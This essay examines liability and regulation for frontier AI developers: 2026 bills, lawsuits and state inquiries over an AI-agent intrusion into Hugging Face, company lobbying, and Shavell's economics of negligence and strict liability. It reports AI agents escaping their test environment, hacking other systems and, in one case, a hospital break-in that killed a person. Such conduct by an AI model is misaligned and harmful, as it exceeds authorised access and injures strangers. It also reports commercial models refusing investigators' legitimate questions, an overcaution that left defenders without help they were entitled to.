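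The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would permanently prohibit superintelligent AI and temporarily pause advanced AI development, according to the news site Forkast. A November 2026 article in Reason magazine reported that it would also outlaw systems with listed "precursor" traits, and argued that this would criminalize today's AI. A developer could break such a law before its system had harmed anyone, so prosecutors would not have to prove that the company caused an injury. The two sides would instead argue over whether the system had the prohibited traits and whether a conviction required proof that its builders knew it did.

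| Measure | Conduct | State of mind | Harm needed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFAA | Unauthorized access | Intent to access the computer | Information obtained, or damage | In force |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Operating an agent that hacks, or building one without reasonable safeguards | Knowledge for operators; "should have known" for developers | A hacking incident | Introduced |
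| GUARD Act | Offering a chatbot that sexually solicits minors or encourages self-harm or violence | Knowledge or reckless disregard, as introduced | A risk to minors, as introduced | Approved by a Senate committee |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Developing prohibited systems | Check the text | None | Introduced |

States may go further. Forkast reports that a Florida proposal would base criminal responsibility on who had practical control of a system and could threaten a company with dissolution. That threat might deter a company that could easily afford the fine PG&E paid, although a court would hesitate to dissolve one with millions of customers.

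### *LASST v. OpenAI* and the state inquiries

On September 29, 2026, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in San Francisco over the July attack. The suit is civil, though it relies on section 502 of California's Penal Code, which forbids knowingly accessing a computer without permission or causing others to do so. LASST wants an injunction barring OpenAI and its agents from entering other people's systems without permission, and it is not asking for damages.

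The phrase "cause to be accessed" fits a company whose agents did the hacking better than the CFAA's wording does. LASST also cites the California law that stops a defendant from arguing that its AI "autonomously caused the harm", according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026). Removing that defense does not prove that OpenAI acted knowingly, so LASST also alleges that OpenAI knew its agents were out of control before they reached Hugging Face, as Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says* reported. The case may depend on what the company's logs and messages show about the period before the breach.

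Another difficulty for LASST is that it was not hacked itself. Section 502 gives its own civil claim to the owner or lessee of the computer or data, so the nonprofit will have to show that it has some other right to sue. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit" but accepts that the breach was a serious incident.

State officials began sooner, in early August, when 15 attorneys general led by Iowa's Brenna Bird told OpenAI to preserve everything "relating in any way" to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). Alabama's attorney general, Steve Marshall, then subpoenaed the company to find out whether its safety controls and oversight had violated consumer-protection law, according to Kanchwala's *OpenAI Under Investigation Over Hugging Face Hack Tied To Cybersecurity Test*. Delaware's Department of Justice, which had approved OpenAI's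 for-profit restructuring a year earlier, also subpoenaed the company, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026).

California went furthest when Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on November 16, alleging that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because the company had tested models it knew to be dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. He accuses OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and of misleading users and the public about its testing. Neither claim requires proof that anyone at the company intended a hack, which may be why the state chose them.

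Bonta wants an injunction, the surrender of profits and $2,500 for each violation of the Unfair Competition Law. The total penalty depends heavily on how violations are counted. If each of the 80 losses of control were one violation, OpenAI would owe $200,000 in penalties. California courts have sometimes counted each person a company deceived as a violation, in which case the penalties for a million misled users would be $2.5 billion.

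OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major laboratory faces. Meta's and Anthropic's disclosures support the claim about other laboratories. The reply is a weak legal defense, because a state can sue one company before others, but it is a fair reason to ask why the other laboratories have not faced similar suits.

None of these cases is a prosecution. *AI Agents Hacking Escapes CFAA Charges Due to 1986 Law* (Mills, 2026) reported that nobody had filed criminal charges over the intrusions as of October 13. Federal prosecutors do not usually confirm investigations, so the lack of an announcement is weak evidence that no criminal investigation exists.

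Two other sets of state suits are easy to confuse with these. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI on October 14. Many of their claims resemble those that states had recently settled with Meta over teenagers' use of social media, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). Florida has sued both OpenAI and Altman personally, alleging that they concealed ChatGPT's dangers (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). That suit shows that a state will pursue a chief executive by name, but it cannot result in a prison sentence.

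### Objections to criminal liability

Many people think it is wrong to imprison somebody for an accident. This objection is strongest against the developer's test in the AI Agent Accountability Act, because a jury would have few settled practices to go by and might find almost any missing safeguard unreasonable after a disaster. Hanousek's conviction shows that American courts do sometimes jail people for ordinary negligence, but under the Clean Water Act that offense is a misdemeanor with a maximum sentence of one year for a first conviction.

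Recklessness seems a better standard than negligence for prison sentences, while negligence could still lead to damages and civil penalties. But a recklessness standard, like SB 3444's exception for recklessness, gives managers a reason not to look for flaws. Mandatory incident reports and outside audits would help, since a manager who has received an auditor's warning can no longer claim to be unaware of the problem. The regulation that developers have asked for could therefore make it easier to prosecute them later.

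Criminal liability could also discourage disclosure. Companies have more reason to fear that a disclosure will become evidence when it could lead to an indictment, and the public knows about many of the 2026 intrusions because the companies reported them. Senator Andy Kim was already worried at the hearing that many incidents never become public. But a company that keeps quiet risks having its victim report the attack first. Hugging Face, for example, discovered the July attack before OpenAI did.

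Legislators can reduce this problem by rewarding prompt reports. The Justice Department already offers to decline prosecution of many companies that report their own crimes, cooperate and fix the cause. Pilots can report mistakes confidentially, and the FAA generally does not use the reports to punish them, except in cases involving accidents or crimes. An AI law could also keep incident reports out of prosecutions, as federal law keeps the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports out of damages suits.

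Security researchers have reason to be nervous about any expansion of the CFAA. Many have long considered it too broad, and Bailey helped develop the policies under which the Justice Department stopped prosecuting good-faith research. Researchers who use agents to test a system with its owner's permission should be safe, because their access is authorized. The agents' developers are more exposed, because a tool for finding flaws is by definition capable of hacking. Its maker therefore always has the knowledge that the bill requires for liability, and its freedom from prosecution depends entirely on whether a jury finds its safeguards reasonable.

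Safeguards can also hinder defenders. Forkast reported that when Hugging Face tried to reconstruct the July attack, commercial AI models refused its questions because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, and it had to use open-weight models instead. A developer facing prison for weak safeguards would probably make its models refuse more requests. Congress could lessen that pressure by directing courts to consider a tool's defensive uses when deciding which safeguards are reasonable.

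## Comparing public calls with lobbying

Developers have published little about being sued or prosecuted, so their actions when a particular bill was close to passing are often the best evidence of what they would accept. In late 2026 Charlie Bullock wrote that Anthropic's leaders had always been good at saying sensible things about frontier-safety legislation, but that people now had to judge the company by its actions. Dario Amodei answered on December 7 with a long account of his own lobbying, according to the Chinese news report *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (凤凰网, 2026). He insisted that Anthropic's conduct had matched its public statements.

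To check whether a company's lobbying matches its public calls for regulation, a reader needs a public call, a bill that would do something similar, and a record of what the company asked legislators to change. All three should date from around the same time, because companies' positions change. A letter proposing amendments is better evidence than a press statement, since it identifies the clauses the company objects to. If the sponsor revises those clauses as requested and the company still opposes the bill, its main objection was probably to something else.

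Some of these records are easy to get. California's committee analyses list the organizations that registered for and against a bill, and the European Commission releases many lobbying papers on request. Federal lobbying reports in the United States show the issues a company lobbied on and how much it spent, but not which side it took.

### OpenAI and the EU AI Act, 2022–2023

The first drafts of the EU's AI Act reserved their strictest duties for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The provider would have to manage the system's risks, document it, keep logs, arrange human oversight and show that the system met the rules before selling it. In 2022 European legislators were considering whether to include general-purpose models in that category.

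OpenAI lobbied against classifying its general-purpose models as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, TIME reported in June 2023, citing documents released by the European Commission. In a paper sent to officials in September 2022, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system by itself, although people could use it in high-risk ways. It also opposed an amendment covering systems whose text or images a person might mistake for human work, and suggested relying on the Act's labeling duties instead. The text that the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave general-purpose models a separate, shorter set of duties. Google and Microsoft had lobbied in the same direction, so it is not possible to say how much OpenAI contributed to this outcome.

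The paper does not directly contradict Sam Altman's request for a licensing agency in May 2023. OpenAI wrote it eight months earlier, before ChatGPT existed, and Altman wanted licences only for models well beyond GPT-3. His remarks in London on May 24, eight days after his Senate testimony, are harder to reconcile with that request, because he was now resisting rules for models OpenAI was already selling after supporting rules for models it had not yet built. He said OpenAI would try to comply with the European law but would stop operating in Europe if it could not. Two days later, he said it had no plans to leave.

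This whole dispute was about ex ante regulation, so it is evidence against the simple account that developers welcome rules and resist only liability.

### California's SB 1047, 2024

SB 1047, by state senator Scott Wiener, combined safety duties with penalties for harm. It would have covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million of computing power to train. In its final form, their developers would have had to:

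- write a safety and security protocol, publish a redacted copy and follow it
- be able to shut the model down completely
- take reasonable care to avoid an unreasonable risk of critical harm
- hire an outside auditor every year, starting in 2026
- report safety incidents within 72 hours

The term "critical harm" covered mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also covered mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with little human oversight and did something that would be a serious crime if a human did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

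For a first violation, the state Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model that took $500 million of computing to train, the maximums are $50 million and $150 million, compared with $1 million under SB 53. The violation had to cause death, injury, property damage or theft, or pose an imminent threat to public safety. A single death could be enough, so a developer that broke its own protocol and caused the hospital break-in might have owed a large penalty. The bill gave private citizens no new right to sue, as GovTech's *Some in Industry Push Back Against California’s AI Regulations* reported, but it did not change their existing negligence claims.

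Meta told Wiener that the bill placed "disproportionate obligations on model developers" and could make them pay for what other people did with their technology. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz set up a website opposing the bill. Wiener replied that the liability was extremely narrow and that developers would probably face it anyway for such catastrophes. According to GovTech, he added that he was only requiring the safety tests that large laboratories had already publicly promised to run.

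In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if Wiener amended it. The version then before the legislature let the state seek penalties for an inadequate safety protocol before anyone was hurt. Anthropic preferred "deterrence rather than pre-harm enforcement", in a passage that readers of the forum LessWrong debated under the title *Re: Anthropic's suggested SB 1047 amendments*. Anthropic argued that the best precautions were still unclear, so the bill should "focus... on holding companies responsible for causing actual catastrophes". Under its proposal, companies could largely decide what their protocols said, but after a catastrophe the quality of a company's protocol would help determine whether it had taken reasonable care. Anthropic also wanted Wiener to drop a proposed state agency for frontier models.

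According to 凤凰网, Amodei has since said that he drafted several alternative structures for the bill, discussed them with its sponsors and wrote most of the letter himself. He said he did this because he believed the governor would almost certainly veto the bill unless at least one large AI company was neutral.

In August, Wiener accepted much of what Anthropic wanted. He dropped the agency and the perjury provision, replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with one to take reasonable care, and limited the main penalties to cases of harm or imminent danger. Anthropic then told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but said it was not certain. Amodei also phoned the governor to repeat the company's position.

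OpenAI publicly opposed the amended bill in a letter on August 21, the day Anthropic wrote to Newsom. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, argued that the bill would threaten California's growth and drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, and that the federal government should set the rules on frontier safety. Wiener pointed out that Kwon did not criticize any provision of the bill in the letter. Altman had addressed his 2023 request to Congress, so OpenAI's preference for a federal law was not new. But the bill included independent audits, which he had requested, and Congress was not close to passing anything comparable.

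The legislature passed SB 1047 at the end of August, with public support from Elon Musk, whose company xAI would have been subject to it. Newsom vetoed it on September 29. He objected that it regulated models by size and cost, whether or not anyone used them in high-risk settings, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 a year later and praised it for requiring disclosure rather than the "prescriptive technical mandates" of 2024. The California State Assembly analysis of SB 53 calls it "much narrower than its predecessor".

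In 2024, Anthropic asked for less regulation before harm and more reliance on liability after it, contrary to the simple account that developers favor regulation and resist liability. This position would have cost the company less than it sounds, because negligence law already applied to developers and a company would pay only if a disaster happened. But Anthropic eventually backed a bill with far larger penalties than those in SB 53, which OpenAI did not back.

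### The Massachusetts evaluation bill, 2026

In July 2026 the Massachusetts Senate added AI provisions to an economic development bill. The provisions would require leading laboratories to get an independent review of their models' catastrophic risks at least every 120 days, according to *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown* (Ryan, 2026). The reviewers would assess whether a model could kill or seriously injure at least 50 people or cause at least $1 billion in property damage. The findings would be public, but the state could not use them to halt development.

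Anthropic calls a Massachusetts AI safety bill "the clearest and strongest AI legislation in the country". Google and OpenAI oppose it, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which relays a report in The Information. Two safety groups, Encode and the Secure AI Project, support the bill.

OpenAI wants Massachusetts to copy Illinois, which requires an annual audit of whether laboratories follow their own guidelines and make legally required disclosures. Donnie Fowler, OpenAI's head of US state policy, compared that audit to an annual car inspection and the Massachusetts reviews to taking the engine apart and putting it back together. He also warned that the reviews would slow the release of cybersecurity models that might protect people from the risks lawmakers fear.

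That warning has some force if each new model needs a review before release, but much less if reviews run on a fixed schedule while the company continues to sell the model. A reader would want to check which the text requires. Fowler's comparison also partly weakens his case, because an inspection that checks only whether a company keeps its promises can miss a dangerous model whose developer promised very little.

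The company's public statements from the same period are mixed. In August, it warned against "fragmented oversight" in letters to Massachusetts lawmakers, which is consistent with the "reverse federalism" of OpenAI's June blueprint. In September, however, Chris Lehane urged states to keep raising the bar. Massachusetts was trying to do that, although the bills he endorsed were all from California.

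Amodei says that after SB 53 passed, Anthropic promoted stronger bills in Massachusetts, Florida, Tennessee, Utah and Louisiana. *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (Beale, 2026) reports that the company's employees gave that money to candidates and political committees while lawmakers were considering the rules. Barry Finegold, the senator who sponsored the AI provisions, spoke at an Axios event whose backdrop carried Anthropic's logo (photograph in Moberg, 2026, *Massachusetts lawmaker says AI growth and guardrails can coexist*). This evidence shows that Anthropic worked hard for the bill, but not that it bought anyone's support.

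The provision may not survive. The House passed its version of the bill 148 to 2 without any frontier-AI rules, and negotiators from both chambers have been trying to reconcile the two versions since July 30. Mendelsohn (2026) reports in *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals* that they were still deadlocked on December 3. If they do not finish by January 5, 2027, the bill dies.

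### Anthropic's leaked federal draft

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The 37-page document never names Anthropic (Rijo, *Draft bill tied to Anthropic would let courts halt AI models*, 2026), but the company confirmed the connection, saying the bill "represents the proposals outlined in Anthropic’s Advanced AI Framework" (Deccan Chronicle, *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers*, 2026).

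The draft covers models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, and includes a $500 million revenue test. Outside evaluators would grade the most powerful models every 180 days, and developers would publish safety plans and report dangerous incidents within days. The penalties for a breach are undecided, with the amounts in brackets or left blank.

Much of the criticism was about the power to block a model, which Amodei had explicitly said in June that the government should have. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the draft's conditions for using this power. The risk must be foreseeable and imminent, involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage, and come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. The Commerce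 Department would then have to petition a federal court and make the case itself.

*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, by Hashim (2026), compares Anthropic's draft bill unfavorably with the July FRONTIER Act. The two bills set nearly identical harm thresholds, so the dispute is mostly about who decides and who checks the models.

| | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act (July text) |
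|---|---|---|
| Who can stop a model | A federal court, if the Commerce Department petitions | The Commerce Secretary, with court review afterward |
| First suspension | 45 days | Up to 45 days |
| Outside evaluators | Register and certify themselves | Need a Commerce Department licence |
| State frontier-safety laws | Preempted | Preempted |
| State courts or legislatures suspending a model over catastrophic risk | Barred | Not expressly barred |

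Under the draft, the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the evaluators. It would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode objected that the draft does not require the court to consider the harm of leaving the model in use. A judge would presumably weigh that harm anyway, since the department has to prove the danger, but the one-sided wording would help the developer's lawyers.

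The evaluators could take payment from the laboratory as long as it did not depend on the result. Bullock predicted that without licensing, evaluators would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would license them and have the Government Accountability Office report every year on whether the audit industry was still independent. Hashim does credit Anthropic with stronger provisions on company security, containment failures and automated AI research.

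Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft translated the June framework into legislative language for a few congressional offices and did not include everything the company wanted. He conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it so that states would keep an important role in setting standards for evaluators and regulating a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. He compared the court petition to how urgent workplace and chemical dangers are handled now, and said the bar should not be so high that nobody ever uses the power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes Cimino at length and rejects the comparison. He argues that a mistake with a frontier model may be irreversible, so officials should take the model down first and argue in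 court later.

According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026), Amodei added in December that the work had gone beyond what he intended and that he had not read the draft. He said he would have read every word twice if it had been a serious attempt to pass a bill. He also argued that a regulator with unlimited discretion may in practice be more lenient than one that has to prove its case in court. That could be true of routine decisions. In an emergency, the delay of going to court matters more, because the model stays in use until a judge acts.

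The draft fits the June framework better than it fits Anthropic's public campaign. The framework had listed court approval as a possible limit on the blocking power. But Quartz (2026) reported that Anthropic had also said state rules should stay in place unless Congress passed something at least as rigorous. The draft that Anthropic was circulating by late September would require evaluations every 180 days and displace state rules on the same subject. If Massachusetts enacted its 120-day reviews, which Anthropic had just called the strongest in the country, the draft would probably replace them with less frequent ones.

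The draft is consistent with what Anthropic had published on damages. Cimino says it preserves state common law on liability and that the harm threshold does not absolve companies, so the hospital patients could still sue for negligence. The bar on state courts would affect injunctions, not damages. The companies could cite a clause like this one against the nonprofits' November suit to stop frontier development.

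### Political spending

Company-backed groups began spending on the 2026 elections in 2025. Much of the money goes through super PACs, which can raise and spend unlimited amounts as long as they do not coordinate with candidates.

| Group | Main AI-industry backers | Amount announced or reported by February 2026 | Early targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | Andreessen Horowitz; OpenAI president Greg Brockman and his wife, Anna | $125 million raised in 2025 | Against Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's RAISE Act |
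| Meta's super PACs | Meta | $65 million | State candidates friendly to the AI industry |
| Public First Action | Anthropic | $20 million from Anthropic | For candidates who support AI safeguards |

These figures predate most of the campaign. The groups' filings with the Federal Election Commission and state regulators have later totals, although a nonprofit such as Public First Action does not have to name all its donors.

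Leading the Future, the industry's largest political fund, began by opposing Bores, who was running for Congress in New York. It attacked him because of the RAISE Act, a disclosure law he wrote that gives injured people no right to sue. OpenAI was not among the fund's announced donors, and Brockman, its president, was spending his own money. It is still awkward for OpenAI that its president helped pay for a campaign against the act's author, and that the company proposed a federal law modeled partly on that act in June 2026.

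Anthropic's money went mostly to the other side of the same dispute. Public First Action also advertised in support of Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican then running for governor. A month later she released the draft of her Trump America AI Act, with its broad liability terms. The advertising is weak evidence that Anthropic wants those terms, because the group had other reasons to support her, including her opposition to preempting state AI laws. But it suggests that a candidate could be willing to let people sue AI companies and still get help from Anthropic's side.

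### Explaining the pattern

Regulatory capture occurs when an industry gains enough influence over its rules or its regulator to make them serve its interests. Representative Thomas Massie, a Kentucky Republican, described it in six steps in response to Amodei's December post. In his account, chief executives write the laws that will regulate them, fund politicians through PACs and see those politicians pass the laws. The regulator then gets broad discretion, the industry shapes how the regulator operates, and consumers suffer. Massie put AI at about the third step. Other critics accused Amodei of using regulation to suppress the open models that compete with Anthropic's.

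Regulatory capture can work by keeping competitors out. If complying with a law costs $20 million a year, a company with $10 billion in revenue spends 0.2 percent of it, while one with $50 million spends 40 percent. Most of the plans and bills discussed here exempt small companies from their heaviest duties, which weakens this version of the argument, but how much depends on what still applies below the revenue threshold. Anthropic's draft has a lower computing threshold than California's law, so it could cover more developers.

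An industry can also benefit from a regulator that is too weak to constrain it, and evaluators who certify themselves fit that description well. Massie's fourth step does not fit Anthropic's draft, however, because the draft would give the Commerce Department very little discretion. Anthropic has also not yet gotten what it wants. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that Amodei's proposals have met a cool reception outside his company.

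Another explanation is that the companies sincerely disagree about which tool works. Anthropic's change of position since 2024 can be read this way. When nobody knows the right precautions, it makes sense to let companies choose them and hold the companies responsible for the results. Once the risks and the tests are better understood, the law can require the tests. But Anthropic's 2026 framework preserves existing legal claims without adding new ones. This explanation would be more convincing if the company had also kept asking for stronger liability, because knowing more about testing does not make damages less useful.

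Companies also say they fear conflicting state laws, an argument OpenAI used in California, Illinois and Massachusetts. But the laws conflict less than the companies suggest. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the California, New York and Illinois laws, along with bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, share core priorities. OpenAI has also applied the argument unevenly. It supported SB 3444, which would have given Illinois a liability shield that California and New York lack. Anthropic's record on this point was better until the leaked draft. In June 2025, Amodei publicly opposed a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, as CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency* reported.

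Uniformity also has drawbacks for everyone else. Bullock called the June House draft the best federal framework yet proposed but judged it harmful on balance because it would preempt so much state law.

Competition between laboratories explains some of the details. Meta gave its models away for anyone to modify, so it had the most to lose in 2024 from being held responsible for what other people did with them. OpenAI objects to reviews that could delay its cybersecurity models. Anthropic said that SB 53 would formalize practices it already followed, so the bill would have required less change from it than from a rival that did not follow them. It also warned that without such a law, competition would tempt laboratories to cut back their safety programs. A careful company has good reason to want such a law, but so does one that simply wants to slow its rivals down. Anthropic had other interests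 at stake too. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* points out that when Anthropic published its June plans, it was preparing to sell shares to the public and fighting the Pentagon in court over being blacklisted. A company in that position might well want courts to check the executive branch's power over it.

Some evidence could help separate these explanations. If the Massachusetts bill fails in January and Anthropic still commissions public, independent reviews every 120 days, it will be harder to argue that Anthropic supported the bill only to burden others. If OpenAI backs a federal bill with equally frequent reviews, its complaint in Massachusetts was probably about uniformity. If it also opposes such reviews in Congress, the complaint was about the reviews. Anthropic's revised draft will also help, particularly its provisions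 on whether evaluators need a licence and whether state courts can still issue injunctions.

There is less evidence about liability, but developers have sometimes accepted it. Anthropic asked for it in 2024, backed an Illinois bill that would have made developers liable for harm to children, and opposed the liability shield in SB 3444, which OpenAI later disavowed. But those episodes concerned catastrophes, children or the protection of existing claims. None required a developer to accept responsibility for injuring a stranger despite taking reasonable care, as Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act draft would. A company's proposed amendments to that draft would be better evidence than another policy paper.

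## What liability would change that regulation does not

Developers have mostly asked for testing, disclosure and audits. If such rules made a company as careful as the threat of damages would, leaving liability out of a proposal would matter only to the people the company injured. Economists have compared regulation and liability since the early 1980s, usually for pollution, medicines or nuclear power, and most of their reasoning applies to AI.

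### Shavell's four factors

Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, made the standard comparison in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (1983; published in a law journal in 1984). He identified four factors that decide whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay for the harm, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. He concluded that liability suits ordinary accidents, while major hazards to health or the environment also need direct rules.

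In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) presents a mathematical model in which each party knows how much harm its own activity could do, but the regulator knows only the average. The regulator therefore sets one standard for everyone, which makes the safer parties spend too much on precautions and lets the more dangerous ones spend too little. Liability avoids this problem because each party weighs its own risk.

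A frontier developer knows its models, its test environments and its staff far better than an official does, which favors liability. But its knowledge has limits, as when OpenAI learned of the July attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face. Shavell extended his model to cases where a regulator knows something the parties don't, and found that liability then works badly if the parties underestimate the danger. A government may have classified information about biological weapons, and an office that receives incident reports from every laboratory may notice a pattern that no single company can see.

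Weil argues that liability has another advantage when experts disagree. Legislators must agree that a risk is serious before they impose an expensive rule, whereas damages depend on the harm that actually happens. This is a good point about legislators, but a developer that doesn't believe in the risk will not spend money to avoid the damages.

Liability gives a developer too little incentive to prevent harms that exceed what it can pay. A frontier developer could easily compensate the five victims in the original hospital case, but it could not pay for a pandemic. Suppose a company can pay $50 billion, and its model has a 0.1 percent chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company's expected liability is only $50 million, so damages would give it one-twentieth of the incentive it should have.

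According to Shavell, injurers often escape liability when the harm is hard to trace, appears years later, or is spread so thinly that no victim finds it worth suing. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, expect that people will generally be able to trace AI harms to particular systems. That seems right for an agent running on its developer's own computers, which keep logs. Tracing is less likely for a scam run with a downloaded model or an intrusion the victim never notices. A victim who finds the right company can still fail in court, for instance because the loss was purely economic.

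A regulator has to check compliance every year, while a court has nothing to do until somebody is hurt. Shavell (2012), in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation*, bases a separate argument for negligence on this difference. For example, if an audit costs $5 million a year, and a $200 million lawsuit has a 1 percent chance of happening in any year, the lawsuit is less expensive, at an average of $2 million a year. This advantage matters less than usual for frontier AI, because there are few companies to audit and even $5 million is small compared with the harms at issue.

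### A $50 million precaution

Suppose a developer can spend $50 million a year on a more secure test environment, with staff watching it around the clock. This precaution would cut the yearly chance that an agent escapes and does $2 billion of harm to strangers from 5 percent to 1 percent. Expected harm would fall by $80 million a year, from $100 million to $20 million, so society would be $30 million a year better off after the cost of the precaution.

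Liability matters most when the victims are strangers to the developer. *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell's (2005) survey of the field, explains that customers who know a product is dangerous can pay less for it or buy another. A hospital harmed by an AI agent it never bought cannot put that pressure on the developer.

If the law requires only a published safety framework, the developer can publish one, skip the $50 million precaution and owe nothing. If the law requires the precaution itself, but sets the penalty at California's level of $1 million, the developer still saves $49 million by skipping it, even if the regulator catches every breach. A yearly penalty would have to exceed $50 million to change the developer's decision, or $125 million if the regulator caught only 40 percent of breaches. Daily fines can reach those sums, and an order blocking a release can cost more, but neither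 helps unless a rule requires this particular precaution.

Under Learned Hand's formula, skipping the precaution is negligent because the precaution costs less than the harm it prevents. A developer that skips it faces $100 million a year in expected damages. The precaution would have prevented only four in five of the accidents, but a court applying the usual "more likely than not" test would hold the developer responsible for all of them, because each was probably preventable. The precaution costs $50 million and removes the liability, so the developer takes it.

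**Strict liability.** A developer that takes the precaution pays $50 million for it and another $20 million in expected damages, because it is also liable for the accidents that still happen. The total is $70 million, compared with $100 million without the precaution, so the developer again takes it.

Negligence and strict liability therefore lead to the same precaution, but they can differ in whether the company runs the tests at all. Suppose the testing program earns $60 million a year before safety costs. Under negligence, the company makes $10 million after those costs and continues testing, while strangers bear $20 million in expected harm. Under strict liability, it would lose $10 million, so it would stop or look for a safer method. Shavell's survey calls this the choice of activity level. Negligence controls it poorly because courts rarely judge how often a defendant should have done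 something. A jury might well find fault with the barrier around OpenAI's 10,000 agents, but it is much less likely to decide that 2,000 agents would have been enough.

The comparison leaves out benefits to other people. If the tests also taught hospitals how to defend themselves, and the company earned nothing from that, strict liability might end a worthwhile program. Funding the tests through a grant or government contract would be better than leaving strangers to pay for the accidents.

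### When victims do not recover or the developer cannot pay

If the victims recover their damages only 40 percent of the time, because they can't trace the agent or prove causation, a negligent developer's expected damages fall from $100 million to $40 million. The precaution still costs $50 million, so the company saves $10 million by skipping it. Strict liability also fails to make the precaution worthwhile, because the developer would pay $58 million a year with it and $40 million without it.

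Next, suppose victims always recover but the developer can pay only $500 million. Others bear any losses above that sum, so the developer's expected damages without the precaution are $25 million a year, and it skips the precaution under either rule.

| Situation | Yearly cost to the developer with the precaution | Yearly cost without it | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 million penalty for skipping it, always enforced | $50 million | $1 million | Skip |
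| Negligence, full recovery | $50 million | $100 million | Take |
| Strict liability, full recovery | $70 million | $100 million | Take |
| Negligence, 40% recovery | $50 million | $40 million | Skip |
| Strict liability, 40% recovery | $58 million | $40 million | Skip |
| Negligence, developer can pay $500 million | $50 million | $25 million | Skip |
| Strict liability, developer can pay $500 million | $55 million | $25 million | Skip |

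All these figures come from one formula in Shavell's 1983 model, which adds the cost of a company's precautions to its expected damages. Expected damages are the chance of an accident, times the chance that victims successfully sue, times the harm or the company's assets, whichever is smaller. If victims may not sue successfully and the harm also exceeds the company's assets, the expected damages without the precaution are only $10 million.

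Under negligence, the precaution stops being worth its cost to the company when victims recover less than half the time, or when the company can pay less than $1 billion. Under strict liability, this happens when victims recover less than 62.5 percent of the time, or when the company can pay less than $1.25 billion. Shavell (1986) explained in *The Judgment Proof Problem* that strict liability fails sooner because care only makes an accident less likely, whereas under negligence a careful company escapes liability altogether and so gains more from taking care.

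Shavell's example in that article was a utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant capable of causing billions in losses. The utility may build a plant it shouldn't and then spend too little on safety. Many AI start-ups are in a similar position. A large company can also deliberately limit its liability by running its riskiest tests through a subsidiary that owns very little. Courts or legislators can counter this by making the parent company liable for the subsidiary's accidents.

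If the only problem is that victims often fail to recover, courts can in principle correct for it by dividing the damages by the chance of recovery. A developer that pays 40 percent of the time would then pay $5 billion instead of $2 billion when it loses. In his survey, Shavell treats this as the main good reason for punitive damages, and thinks that without some such reason they tend to make people too cautious. However, larger awards do not help when a company has only $500 million, because it cannot pay them.

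### Punitive damages for near-disasters

Gabriel Weil proposes a way around that limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*. Some AI accidents will be small enough for the developer to pay for, but will show that it risked a catastrophe it could not have paid for. In those cases, Weil would let courts add punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe it risked, even if nobody at the company was malicious or reckless. The hospital break-in is this kind of accident, because it killed one person but the same weak barrier might have let an agent into every hospital in the state.

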